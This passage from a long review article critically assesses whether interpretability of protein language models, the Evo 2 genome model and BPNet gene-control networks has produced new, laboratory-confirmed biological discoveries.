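In the first two cases the feature revealed a gap in Swiss-Prot, but people had already recorded the answer elsewhere. Only the third finding could be new, and Simon and Zou did not test it in a laboratory. Even if it is right, it would add a fact about some enzymes rather than a new kind of binding site.

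Features that help to predict something but have no known meaning are more interesting. Adams and colleagues found some and suggest that they are involved in unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* used a model trained to predict how much heat nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, can withstand. Some features for high stability were active on known causes, such as disulfide bonds, and others on amino acids whose role in stability nobody had characterised. Experts interpreted the features by hand, and the paper calls these amino acids candidates. Changing them in real nanobodies and measuring the melting temperature would directly test whether they affect stability.

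Biohub's best example of a discovery confirmed in the laboratory is TMEM65, a membrane protein linked to disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. In Benchling's interview *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido of Biohub says that the ESM Atlas revealed similarities between TMEM65, whose function was unknown, and proteins that transport ions, and that experiments have since confirmed the connection. Vetralla, Kahsay and colleagues (2025) found in *TMEM65-dependent Ca2+ extrusion safeguards mitochondrial homeostasis* that extra TMEM65 increased the removal of calcium from mitochondria, in a process that depends on sodium or lithium. Dojindo's *Molecular Control of Mitochondrial Ca2+ Efflux in Neurons* (2026) summarises a second 2025 study, which found that TMEM65 is necessary and sufficient for the exchange of sodium and calcium.

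Both studies came out before Biohub released the Atlas. The model cannot have learned their results, because it trained only on sequences, and Candido says the team had built it about a year and a half earlier. But the people who picked TMEM65 as an example could have known the answer. In a map of 6.8 billion proteins, some unexplained protein will sit near the right relatives by chance, so one success means little without a count of the failures. A dated list of predictions, published before the experiments, would be far more convincing.

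Candido's other example is a region of the Atlas that contains CRISPR gene-editing proteins, the more recently discovered gene editor Fanzor, and several new systems. Because the new systems are in the same region as known gene editors, they may edit genes too, which laboratories could test.

Biohub did run its own laboratory experiments on proteins designed with ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC. For five targets in cancer and immunology, between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound the target. The predictions are evidently good enough to design useful proteins. But the designs came from searching for sequences that the predictor rated well, so the results don't show that anyone learned something from a feature.

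Hu and colleagues give the longest list of candidates, 169,859 groups of poorly characterised proteins that may be enzymes. They chose the groups by searching for keywords in the names of known domains, not by using ESMC's features. Their counts for the seven main enzyme classes add up to only 24,567, and the candidates have not yet been tested in the laboratory.

The results are two gaps in a database, one untested suggestion about binding sites, some features with no known meaning, and one match with earlier experiments. None of these studies used a feature to predict something unknown and then confirmed the prediction in the laboratory.

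### Unlabelled proteins that were not new

A protein without a label can be mistaken for a discovery. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes a search through about 600 unexplained proteins from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used ESM-2's activations directly, without an autoencoder. About 90 proteins were far from every protein with a known function and formed 31 small clusters, as undiscovered families might.

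The team then searched databases for similar sequences. Of the 600 proteins, 94% had a near-identical match and 32 had no relative. Only 7 of the 90 were among these 32. A protein's distance from known proteins in ESM-2's activations had almost no correlation with whether it lacked relatives (0.03). The team also predicted the structures of the 32 and found no new folds.

Lindsey concludes that most of these proteins aren't new. Their sequences aren't, but 82% of the matches were to proteins labelled "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical", so nobody knows what they do either. A language model could still help to discover their functions. A probe on ESM-2's activations assigned a broad role to 61 of the 600, at a confidence level where it was right about nine times in ten. These would be new facts about particular proteins, expressed in categories that biologists already use.

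Researchers could easily use Swiss-Prot's history to test whether features can predict such facts. They could match features to the labels in an old copy of the database, list every protein where a feature is active but the label is missing, and count how many of those labels curators added later. They could then do the same with BLASTp for comparison. Unlike three chosen examples, this would give a success rate.

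### Can a language model describe something that nobody knows?

Thousands of features match no label, so researchers have used language models to describe them. Simon and Zou gave Claude data on about 40 proteins for each of 1,200 features and had it describe each feature, then asked it to predict from that description how active the feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. But Claude also received the database information about those other proteins, so a description such as "active on glycosyltransferases" could lead to accurate predictions just by matching a name.

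One of Claude's descriptions did go beyond the Swiss-Prot labels, identifying a feature for the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that occurs in proteins with many different functions. But biologists had already named this structure, and a language model that has read the scientific literature can fill gaps in a database without finding anything new.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) treat a feature's description as a hypothesis and test its predictions. They studied features from Boltz-1, the predecessor of the structure model that Migliorini and colleagues examined. First they checked whether each feature had a recognisable pattern. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five short stretches of protein, four where the feature was active and one where it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Of 141 features, 17 passed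 the threshold of 50% correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

This test mostly detected features that respond mainly to one kind of amino acid. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3% of all trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. A feature for an unknown kind of site that involved several different amino acids could easily have failed.

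In a separate step, Claude wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and Jedryszek and Crook turned the sentence into predictions. For example, "Active on amino acids that bind zinc" predicts that the feature will be active on zinc sites more often than expected by chance. They measured enrichment within each type of amino acid. If 2% of all histidines bind zinc, and 20% of the histidines where the feature is active do so, the enrichment is tenfold. If they had compared with all amino acids, a feature could have looked enriched for zinc sites just because it prefers histidine.

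All 17 descriptions were right about which amino acid the feature preferred, which is expected because Claude had seen the amino acids highlighted. The claims about context, such as zinc binding, held in 11 of the 16 cases the researchers could test. The clearest success was a feature for the histidine in a three-letter motif found in kinases. It was active on 9 of the 23 examples in the data, a 114-fold enrichment among histidines. The five failures matter for unknown biology because the descriptions may have sounded plausible but added a context that wasn't there, although some of the tests had too little data to be conclusive.

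Features that were active only in particular contexts did best, with 9 of 10 context claims holding. But they often did not reappear when the researchers trained another autoencoder on the same activations from a different random starting point. Four of the five features for functional sites that had passed the odd-one-out test did not reliably recur. Features in general seem to recur more often, and *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* reports that 78% of them converge between ESM-2 and a later model, ESM-3, compared with 14.2% by chance. A list from a single autoencoder can still miss the specific features that a biologist would most want, and keeping only the features that recur would discard many of them.

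Jedryszek and Crook's method partly explains why the motifs they confirmed were already well known. Claude saw nearby Swiss-Prot annotations when it wrote the descriptions, and the researchers tested those descriptions against curated annotations. They say that claims beyond the existing annotations may need laboratory experiments.

A description could still be new. A language model can write that a feature is active on histidines two positions after a glycine on the protein's surface, even if no such site has a name, and researchers could test that on new sequences and predicted structures without labels. This would show where the feature is active but not what the site does. If nobody has studied the site, no text available to the language model explains its function.

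Existing measurements might help biologists choose which unlabelled features to study first. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used deep mutational scans, experiments that measure the effects of a large number of mutations in a protein. The protein lost more function when a mutation pushed a labelled feature below its normal level at more positions. Researchers could run the same analysis on unlabelled features. Any that tracked the loss of function equally well would probably mark something the protein needs.

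## Evo 2: reading a genome model

Protein models can't help with most of the human genome, because less than 2% of it codes for proteins. Evo 2 works on the DNA itself. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the team trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants, animals and people. It learned to predict the next letter (A, C, G or T) from the letters before it. The two main versions have 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, and the model can process up to a million letters at once.

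### Scoring mutations without labels

Everyone's DNA contains many small variants, and doctors often can't tell which of them cause disease. Without any training for the task, Evo 2 can score a variant much as a protein model scores a mutation. As *Foundation-model-guided radiogenomic discovery linking cancer genomes to cancer scans* (2026) explains, researchers compare the probabilities of the normal and the mutated sequence:

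log P(sequence) = log p(letter 1) + log p(letter 2, given letter 1) + …

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(normal sequence)

Suppose the model gives the normal letter a probability of 0.8 and the mutated letter 0.1. The mutation also lowers the probability of each of the next three letters from 0.9 to 0.6. The mutated sequence is then 8 × 1.5³ = 27 times less probable, and the score is −log 27, or about −3.3. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so a sequence that is improbable compared with surviving genomes is more likely to be broken.

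Arc Institute reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate in separating harmless from potentially harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. *Beyond the Black Box* tested the same kind of score on ACVRL1, a gene linked to an inherited blood vessel disease, and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful variant gets a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Evo 2 reached 0.797, with a wide confidence interval (0.656 to 0.921) because only 13 of the 309 variants were harmless. On 39 variants that several tools had scored, it reached 0.708, against 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind predictor that works on proteins.

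The scores are least useful for variants that change how active a gene is. Wu, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel, a foundation model of human genetic variation*, found that Evo 2 was close to guessing at identifying the variants that probably cause differences in gene activity between people. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, offer a reason. Many different sequences can produce the same gene activity, so evolution only weakly constrains individual DNA letters, and a model trained to predict letters gets only a weak signal.

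Evo 2 may also score sequences by how natural they look without representing how genes work. In *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025) assembled working artificial genes from the parts of distantly related species, then moved one part to a place where the gene could not function, such as putting the signal that ends copying before the stretch that needs copying. Of the 12 models they tested, only Evo 2's 7-billion-parameter version and one other consistently gave the broken genes lower probabilities. Every model got worse at distinguishing working genes from broken ones as the original gene looked less natural. They conclude that the models match patterns and do not understand gene expression. But they tested only the models' output probabilities, and the activations might contain more information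 about how genes work.

### Features for genes and embedded viruses

Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied those activations with Arc. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that its researchers trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, then focused on layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. Choosing the layer this way favours features that biologists can already recognise.

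The layer has 4,096 activations for each letter of DNA. The autoencoder has 32,768 features and keeps only the strongest ones across a batch of letters. For example, with an average of 10 features per letter and a batch of 100 letters, it keeps the 1,000 highest scores, so a letter in a complicated region could use 30 features and one in a plain region only two. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on equal amounts of DNA from prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) and eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals.

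Naming the features is harder than in a language model, because nobody can see a theme in a few hundred letters of DNA. Goodfire and Arc therefore started from things the model would need in order to predict DNA well, and looked for features that matched them. The blog post *contrastive feature search* explains how researchers find a feature for coding sequences, the stretches that specify proteins. They average every feature's activity over the coding letters and over the non-coding letters, subtract one set of averages from the other, and keep the ten or so features with the largest differences.

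Suppose three features have average activities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 in coding DNA and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 elsewhere. The first is the most active in coding DNA, but it is equally active elsewhere and may only mark the DNA as bacterial. The procedure picks the second because its average is 0.5 higher in coding DNA, while the other two averages don't change.

Goodfire reports features for:

- coding sequences
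- the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene that cells keep and cut out when they make a protein)
- the genes for two kinds of RNA that help to build proteins
- prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in the DNA of bacteria
- helices and sheets, the common shapes into which protein chains fold

The features for protein shapes are the most surprising, because Evo 2 trained only on DNA, so it had to get from DNA letters to amino acids to shape. Goodfire compared the helix and sheet features in a stretch of the *E. coli* genome containing the gene *tufB* with the structure that AlphaFold 3 predicts for the protein, and the features marked the corresponding parts. Goodfire also scored many features against known annotations with the domain-based F1 that Simon and Zou used for proteins, so its catalogue has the same bias towards what people have already labelled.

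### Telling a feature from a coincidence

With 32,768 features to choose from, some will fit any label by luck. If one feature in a thousand passed a test by chance, about 33 would pass. So a good match on the data researchers used to pick a feature is weak evidence, and they need to test the feature on genomes outside that data.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the prophage feature, number 19,746, by running Evo 2 and the autoencoder on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was cleanly active in the prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples, and about 0.79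 for geNomad, an established prophage detector. The feature is clearly related to prophages, but it is less reliable than a few clean pictures would suggest.

A feature can also track something that is only correlated with the label. Genes differ in length and in their share of the letters G and C, and species differ in both. Lindsey and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the letters of each sequence, which keeps its composition but destroys the order. The scores of classifiers trained on various genome models to tell viral from bacterial DNA fell to between 0 and 0.13, so composition explained little of their success.

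In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) looked for genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. They paired nearly every resistance gene with another gene of similar length and composition from the same genome. A simple probe on layer 26 reached an AUROC of 0.888 on genomes it had not seen, and a probe that gave more weight to informative DNA letters reached 0.977. The autoencoder's features were less consistent than the probes. The team chose and displayed those features on the same data, and describes them only as candidates.

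Neither kind of test shows that Evo 2 uses a feature. Goodfire tried changing features to control the DNA the model generates, but reports only early signs of success. Nagai and colleagues add that a single feature often captures a fragment of a concept or a mixture of several. They recommend virtual experiments, in which researchers insert, remove or move a piece of DNA and see whether the feature changes as they would expect from its name.

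Such checks are rare in genomics. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods to biological data. By the model's count, 86% used a single method and 2.81% tested the results in a laboratory. Zhou, Huang and Li also applied five attribution methods to the same predictions by three other genome models. The two methods that agreed best had an average rank correlation of only 0.373. For two of the five DNA-binding proteins studied, the methods hardly ever highlighted the true binding site, but it was still easy to find examples where an explanation looked right.

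### Unannotated regions

Goodfire hoped to extract new biological knowledge, and an obvious place to look for it would be an unannotated region where a feature is active. But most of the examples Goodfire describes come from well-annotated genomes, where people can check them.

Lindsey and colleagues searched 80 genomes for unknown prophages and found 305 regions that the reference data did not list, each flagged by at least two of the classifiers they tested. They reviewed the genes in every region by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages, 92 possible and 191 weak or something else, often another kind of mobile DNA. One of the best candidates is a stretch of about 44,000 DNA letters in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, with eight genes for building and filling a virus's head and ten for its tail. This is strong circumstantial evidence, since a working phage needs such genes. But the classifiers,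 not feature 19,746, flagged these regions, and the team's review used existing gene annotations and no laboratory experiments. Like the unlabelled proteins in Swiss-Prot, the 22 regions would be missing entries in a category that biologists already know.

Goodfire reports that Evo 2's activations arrange species along a curved surface that reflects how closely they are related. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) roughly reproduced this result. The finding is good evidence that the model recovered evolutionary relationships from DNA alone, but biologists had already worked out those relationships and needed them to recognise the pattern.

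Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) lists laboratory confirmations of DNA that researchers designed with Evo models, but none of regions that a feature marked. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* names the company's work on a blood test for Alzheimer's disease, not Evo 2, as the company's first discovery.

### Explaining variants with the Mayo Clinic

Goodfire's 2026 project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital and research group, aimed to turn Evo 2's activations into explanations that doctors could read. The team worked with ClinVar, a public database of 4.2 million human genetic variants and their effects on health, which are uncertain for roughly 2 million of them. *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes two separate readings of the activations.

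One probe uses Evo 2's activations to predict whether a variant causes disease. It compares the activations for the normal and mutated sequences and records which activations occur together, because averaging each activation separately loses this information. Suppose two activations are (1, 1) at one letter and (0, 0) at the next, while in another sequence they are (1, 0) and then (0, 1). Both sequences average (0.5, 0.5), but the average product of the two activations is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

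The other reading uses probes for known biology, such as binding sites, protein domains and the places where cells cut introns out. Comparing the probes' predictions for the normal and mutated sequences gives a profile of what the variant probably disrupts. A language model then writes an explanation from the profile, the disease prediction and information about the gene. The published dataset, *EVEE* (2026), has about 4,900 probe outputs for each of 4,252,870 variants.

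Goodfire reports these results itself:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Disease prediction, 839,000 single-letter variants | AUROC 0.997 |
| Disease prediction, short insertions and deletions | AUROC 0.991 |
| Explanations of 154 well-studied variants, graded by a language model | 3.8 out of 5 |
| The same, written without Evo 2's profiles | 2.8 out of 5 |

The preprint *EVEE* (Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reports 833,000 variants for the first test. The Mayo Clinic also has an interest in the outcome through its financial stake in the technology, which Goodfire discloses.

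Part of the very high AUROC of 0.997 may come from easy comparisons. Variants that cut a protein short usually cause disease, and those that leave it unchanged usually don't. Suppose half of the harmful variants cut the protein short, half of the harmless ones leave it unchanged, and the rest of both groups swap one amino acid. A rule based only on these three types would reach an AUROC of 0.875. Arc Institute summarises a test on farm animals in which Evo 2's AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.844 when the researchers compared only variants of the same type. Goodfire says that its probe also beats other tools within each type, which partly answers this objection.

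The probe could also learn which genes tend to have harmful variants. Goodfire warns of this shortcut in its work on a protein model, where it made sure that similar proteins didn't appear in both the training and test data. Its post on the Evo 2 probe doesn't explain how it split the data. The probe also predicted laboratory measurements of mutations in four genes, including BRCA1, which is better evidence because those measurements don't depend on ClinVar's labels.

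The explanations have weaker support. A language model graded them, and experts had already reviewed the 154 variants thoroughly, so their mechanisms may be the easiest to describe. The disease score and the disruption profile also come from different probes, so an explanation might correctly mention a damaged binding site while the score depended on something else in the activations. To test this, researchers could remove the activations that represent the binding site and check whether the disease score falls.

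Goodfire calls the explanations hypotheses and says that its annotation probes can show only known mechanisms. A correct explanation of an uncertain variant would still be new. Researchers can check the April 2026 predictions against later ClinVar classifications, as long as they leave out any classification that relied on EVEE. They could check protein features against later Swiss-Prot labels in much the same way.

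## Gene control: rules read from a network and tested in cells

Evo 2's scores are weakest for the DNA that controls how active a gene is. Another kind of network trains on both DNA sequences and laboratory measurements of gene control. Researchers analyzed one such network, BPNet, to extract rules about how proteins bind to DNA. They then tested some of its predictions by editing the DNA of living cells.

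### Proteins that bind to short patterns

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA, and they differ because they use different genes. Much of the difference comes from transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. Each binds best to a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. Nanog, for example, helps keep stem cells in their unspecialised state, and in a test tube it binds to the sequence GCCATCA. A given seven-letter sequence occurs by chance about once in every 16,000 letters, or more than 100,000 times in a mouse genome, and Nanog does not bind everywhere its motif occurs.

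Biologists suspected that neighbouring motifs, and the distances between them, help determine where a factor binds. Experiments with altered sequences supported this, but searches of whole genomes for unusually common spacings rarely found rules. One difficulty is that genomes are full of retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves many times. Every copy starts out with the same motifs at the same distances, so a spacing can be common without affecting binding.

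### Training BPNet

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, measured where four transcription factors (Nanog, Oct4, Sox2 and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. An enzyme digests each DNA fragment from the end until a bound protein stops it, so the stopping points mark the protein's position almost to the exact DNA letter. They found 147,974 regions, each 1,000 letters long, where at least one factor bound. They trained BPNet on most of these regions to predict the number of stopping points at each letter from the sequence alone.

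BPNet's first layer looks for patterns in windows of 25 letters, and nine more layers combine them over longer distances. Training reduces this number:

loss = −log P(observed profile, given the predicted shape) + λ [log(1 + n observed) − log(1 + n predicted)]²

The part before the plus sign measures how well BPNet predicts the way stopping points are spread across a region. The part after it compares the observed and predicted totals, and λ sets the weight of that comparison.

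On three chromosomes kept out of training, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments. The team suggests that the total also depends on things outside the 1,000 letters, such as how tightly the cell has packed the surrounding DNA. So they drew their rules from the predicted shapes.

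### From scores for letters to a list of motifs

To see which letters BPNet relied on, the team used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the letters of the input:

f(sequence) − f(reference) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here f is the network's output, the reference is a blank input, and each c is one letter's contribution. A second program, TF-MoDISco, collected stretches with high contributions, lined up the similar ones and averaged them, producing 51 motifs.

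A letter can occur in nearly every copy of a pattern and have almost no influence on the prediction, so averaging contributions gives different results from counting letters. Eighteen of the 51 motifs were unusually long, and most of them came from retrotransposons. Counting letters would have made the whole repeated sequence look important, but averaging contributions identified the short parts where factors bind.

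The other 33 motifs were recognisable binding patterns, and the team chose 11 to represent them. Two belonged to Zic3 and Esrrb, which the team had not measured. BPNet had learned these motifs because they helped to predict where the four measured factors bind. In new experiments, the team then found that Zic3 bound strongly at the predicted sites, while Esrrb's signal there was more diffuse.

### Experiments on sequences that do not exist

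A list of motifs doesn't show whether the distance between them matters. To find out, the team placed one motif, A, in the middle of 128 random sequences and recorded the average height of the predicted binding peak. They then added another motif, B, at a chosen distance and calculated:

effect of B on A = (h_AB − (h_B − h_0)) / h_A

The predicted height at A's position is h_AB with both motifs, h_A with A alone, h_B with B alone and h_0 with neither. Subtracting h_B − h_0 from h_AB removes any signal that spills over from motif B. If h_A is 10, h_AB is 18, h_B is 3 and h_0 is 1, the effect is (18 − 2) / 10 = 1.6, so motif B makes the predicted binding at A 60% stronger.

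Researchers can give the network any DNA sequence, so they can change the distance between two motifs and keep everything else the same. In a real genome, pairs of motifs with different spacings usually differ in many other ways too. Averaging the network's predictions over random background sequences cancels out most accidental patterns. Testing every distance up to 160 letters takes about 20,000 invented sequences for one pair of motifs, which is easy on a computer but impractical to do by editing cells one at a time.

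The virtual experiments predicted that a nearby Sox2 motif strengthens Nanog binding, but that a Nanog motif has little effect on Sox2 binding. The effect was strongest when the motifs were less than 35 letters apart. A combined Oct4–Sox2 motif helped other factors bind at distances of up to about 150 letters, roughly the length of DNA wrapped around the proteins in a nucleosome, the unit in which cells package their DNA. This fits earlier evidence that Oct4 and Sox2 can open up packed DNA for other proteins.

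### One turn of the helix

The predicted boost to Nanog binding from a second Nanog motif rose and fell repeatedly as the distance between the motifs changed. The contributions of the letters around Nanog motifs rose and fell in the same way, once every 10.5 letters (±0.3). This matches the double helix, which makes a full turn every 10 to 11 letters, so Nanog binds best when the second motif is on the same side of the DNA. Two motifs 21 letters apart are two turns apart and face the same side, while two motifs 16 letters apart are about one and a half turns apart and face opposite sides.

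The pattern also appears in the real genome, where the Nanog motifs that BPNet identified tend to be multiples of about 10.5 letters apart and Nanog's measured binding is higher at those spacings. Five networks trained on different parts of the data all found the pattern. *MEPP* describes a different method, which compares the positions of motifs with the strength of binding. Across more than 3 million sequences around Nanog motifs, it found that Sox2 motifs were associated with Nanog binding in a pattern that repeats about every 10 letters.

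Biologists had long suspected that the turn of the helix could matter for gene control, and knew of similar effects in bacterial proteins. Avsec and colleagues found that Nanog has this preference and the other three factors do not. Earlier studies of Nanog had missed it, although it was present in the genome and in the binding data. Standard motif searches didn't reveal it, and neither did a single-layer version of BPNet, which took in too little of the surrounding sequence. The cause is still unknown. Nanog may touch its partners directly, or it may prefer the exposed side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome.

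### Editing the DNA of living cells

To test BPNet's predictions, the team chose a region of mouse chromosome 10 with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 letters apart. They used CRISPR to change two letters in one motif or the other, made three separate cell lines for each edit, and measured binding again:

| Edit | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 motif, from TTG to AGG | Lost | Almost lost near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
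| Nanog motif, from TGA to GGC | Unchanged | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

All four results matched the predictions, including the one-way relationship between the two factors. This is much stronger support than any protein or genome feature has received in the studies described so far, because the researchers tested the predictions by changing cells.

The edits tested only indirectly whether binding depends on the turn of the helix. Destroying the Nanog motif weakened the periodic binding around it, as BPNet predicted, but neither edit changed the distance between two motifs. A direct test would insert five letters between neighbouring motifs, which should put them on opposite sides of the helix and weaken Nanog's binding. Inserting ten letters instead should restore most of the binding. The team also edited only one region, chosen because it showed periodic binding, so the experiment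 can't show how often the predictions hold elsewhere.

### When an invented sequence misleads

A virtual experiment measures the network's behaviour, which may differ from the cell's when a sequence is unlike anything in the training data. For example, a cluster of Nanog motifs and an Oct4–Sox2 motif might always occur together in the training data, with binding of 10 where both are present and 1 where both are absent. One network could learn to predict the extra binding from the cluster alone and another from the Oct4–Sox2 motif alone, and both would fit the data perfectly. If researchers then insert only the cluster into a random sequence, the first network predicts 10 and the second predicts 1, and nothing in the training data shows which is right.

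BPNet's virtual experiments carry this risk because they used random sequences, while the network had trained only on regions where a factor bound. Avsec and colleagues therefore also replaced motifs in real sequences with random letters. The same patterns appeared, but the effects were smaller. The team suggests that natural motifs are weaker than the ideal ones inserted into the random sequences, and that other motifs nearby may compensate for a lost one. The network may also have exaggerated the effects in random sequences. Agreement among the five networks doesn't rule this out, because they share a design and much of their data.

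In their review, Nagai and colleagues describe this as a general problem for models that predict gene control. Researchers usually test these models on chromosomes left out of training, but similar sequences occur on different chromosomes, so the test can be easier than it looks. Natural genomes also contain only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. They argue that misleading explanations may come from a model that generalises poorly rather than from the method used to interpret it. They recommend training on experiments that deliberately alter DNA, because these provide information about causes, and using the models' failures to choose the next experiments.

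Comparing two networks can remove some errors. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* used BPNet to study how the protein MORC3 closes off certain repeated sequences. The researchers trained one network on normal human immune cells and another on cells without MORC3, then inserted 1 to 35 copies of the same motif into background sequences. Only the network for normal cells predicted that large clusters of the motif would be less accessible. Errors that both networks make on these artificial sequences would mostly cancel out.

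### PISA: which letter affects which position

Ordinary attribution gives each letter one score for its effect on a whole region, which can hide a motif that raises the signal in some places and lowers it in others. If a motif lowers the predicted signal by 4 at its centre and raises it by 2 on each side, its total score is zero. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with PISA, a method that calculates a separate score for every pair of positions. The score P(i→j) is the contribution of the letter at position i to the prediction at position j.

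In fruit fly embryos, PISA showed that a repeated CA sequence creates a narrow dip in DNA accessibility, with slightly higher accessibility on either side. The dip did not appear in ordinary scores for the total signal. When the team replaced 712 of these repeats with other letters in the model, the predicted dip flattened but the predicted total signal hardly changed. PISA also shows how far a motif's influence extends. In the mouse stem cell data, Nanog motifs affected binding only close by, while an Oct4–Sox2 motif affected it over about 150 letters.

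PISA also revealed that a network had learned a bias from the experiment behind its training data. To map nucleosomes, biologists use an enzyme, MNase, that digests the DNA between them. MNase cuts more often where there are many As and Ts, so a network trained on its cuts learns this bias along with the positions of nucleosomes. A letter that helps to position a nucleosome should influence the cuts at both ends of the nucleosome, while a letter that only attracts the enzyme influences only the nearby end. If a letter contributes 5 to the cut at the near end and 2 at the far end, then 2 of the 5 comes from its effect on the nucleosome and the other 3 from its effect on the enzyme.

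McAnany and colleagues used this subtraction to train a network on yeast data with the enzyme's preference largely removed. *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* (2026), from the Stowers Institute, describes separating bias from biology as the step that made the new findings possible. The corrected network relied on motifs already known to affect nucleosomes. Before the correction, these had been hard to tell apart from the enzyme's preferences, and a researcher could have mistaken one of those preferences for a new motif.

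The team then inserted nucleosome-positioning motifs throughout the yeast genome in the model and found 4,498 barriers, places that stop a motif's influence from spreading. More than half were within 100 letters of boundaries in yeast DNA folding that a separate kind of experiment had found. Many barriers consist of several runs of the letter A. No known yeast transcription factor binds to these runs, and nobody understands how they form a barrier, so the mechanism is a good candidate for new biology.

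McAnany and colleagues also tested predictions in living yeast. They used the network to design changes of at most three letters that would move a nucleosome off a binding site near the gene *PHO5*. In the main design, two of the three changes created a motif for Abf1, a protein already known to position nucleosomes. After the team made the changes with CRISPR, the nucleosome moved as predicted. One of two other designs also worked. These results are encouraging, but three designs are too few to estimate how reliable the network is.

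### Better predictions and readable rules

Prediction has improved greatly since BPNet, which reads 1,000 letters and predicts the binding of four proteins in one kind of cell. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome 2, which BPNet's first author, Žiga Avsec, helped develop. It takes a million letters and a description of a cell type or state, and predicts gene activity, accessibility, protein binding and several other measurements.

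Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that the model found twice as many of the variants that change gene activity in particular cell types as the first AlphaGenome and specialised models did. They compared the models at a setting where 90% of the variants a model picks out are correct.

The developers of AlphaGenome 2 trained eight networks on real measurements, then trained a single network to reproduce their average predictions on randomly mutated DNA. Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks, so the single network's predictions in virtual experiments should be steadier. Errors that all eight share remain, because this step adds no new measurements of mutated DNA.

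The main results that Gayoso and colleagues list are predicted links between control regions and the genes they affect, and predicted scores for about 7 million common variants. Google's *AlphaGenome Atlas*, which presents predictions from the first AlphaGenome, describes a researcher who grouped variants by their predicted effects and found 22% more genetic associations outside the genes. Considering only the top 1% of variants, the researcher identified 19 regions linked to body mass index. A biologist can usefully learn where to look from such results, but they are facts about particular places in the genome, not rules.

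Smaller networks have continued to yield rules. *ChromBPNet*, which extended BPNet's approach to DNA accessibility, reports that a fairly short list of motifs is enough to predict which DNA is open in several kinds of cell. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* tested 138 combinations of motifs and found that 67 had a larger effect than the motifs' separate effects would suggest. Some worked best when the motifs were a specific distance apart, often about 7 or 11 DNA letters. The preferred spacing for the cancer-related protein p53 matched the known one, and a few other combinations may have spacing rules that nobody had described.

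These rules leave out some of the useful information that the networks learned. When Avsec and colleagues predicted how accessibility changes in cells that lose Oct4 or Sox2, a simple formula using the activations of BPNet's last shared layer did better than one using only the motifs they had extracted. McAnany and colleagues acknowledge that PISA's pictures clearly show motifs cooperating, but that there is no mathematical method for turning the pictures into general rules. Nagai and colleagues add that people still do most of the interpretation by hand, and that accurate models may have learned only coarse associations, a "blurry vision" of gene control.

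More accurate networks have therefore given people some rules they can understand, but far fewer than the improvement in accuracy might suggest. The clearest one, Nanog's preference for partners on the same side of the helix, came from careful virtual experiments with a network that is tiny by current standards. Researchers could measure progress on rules directly by fitting a short, readable formula to a network's predictions and checking how much of the network's accuracy the formula keeps. Nagai and colleagues describe methods that do this, but they need so much computation that they have so far been limited to selected stretches of DNA.

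## Alzheimer's disease: a blood signal found by opening a model

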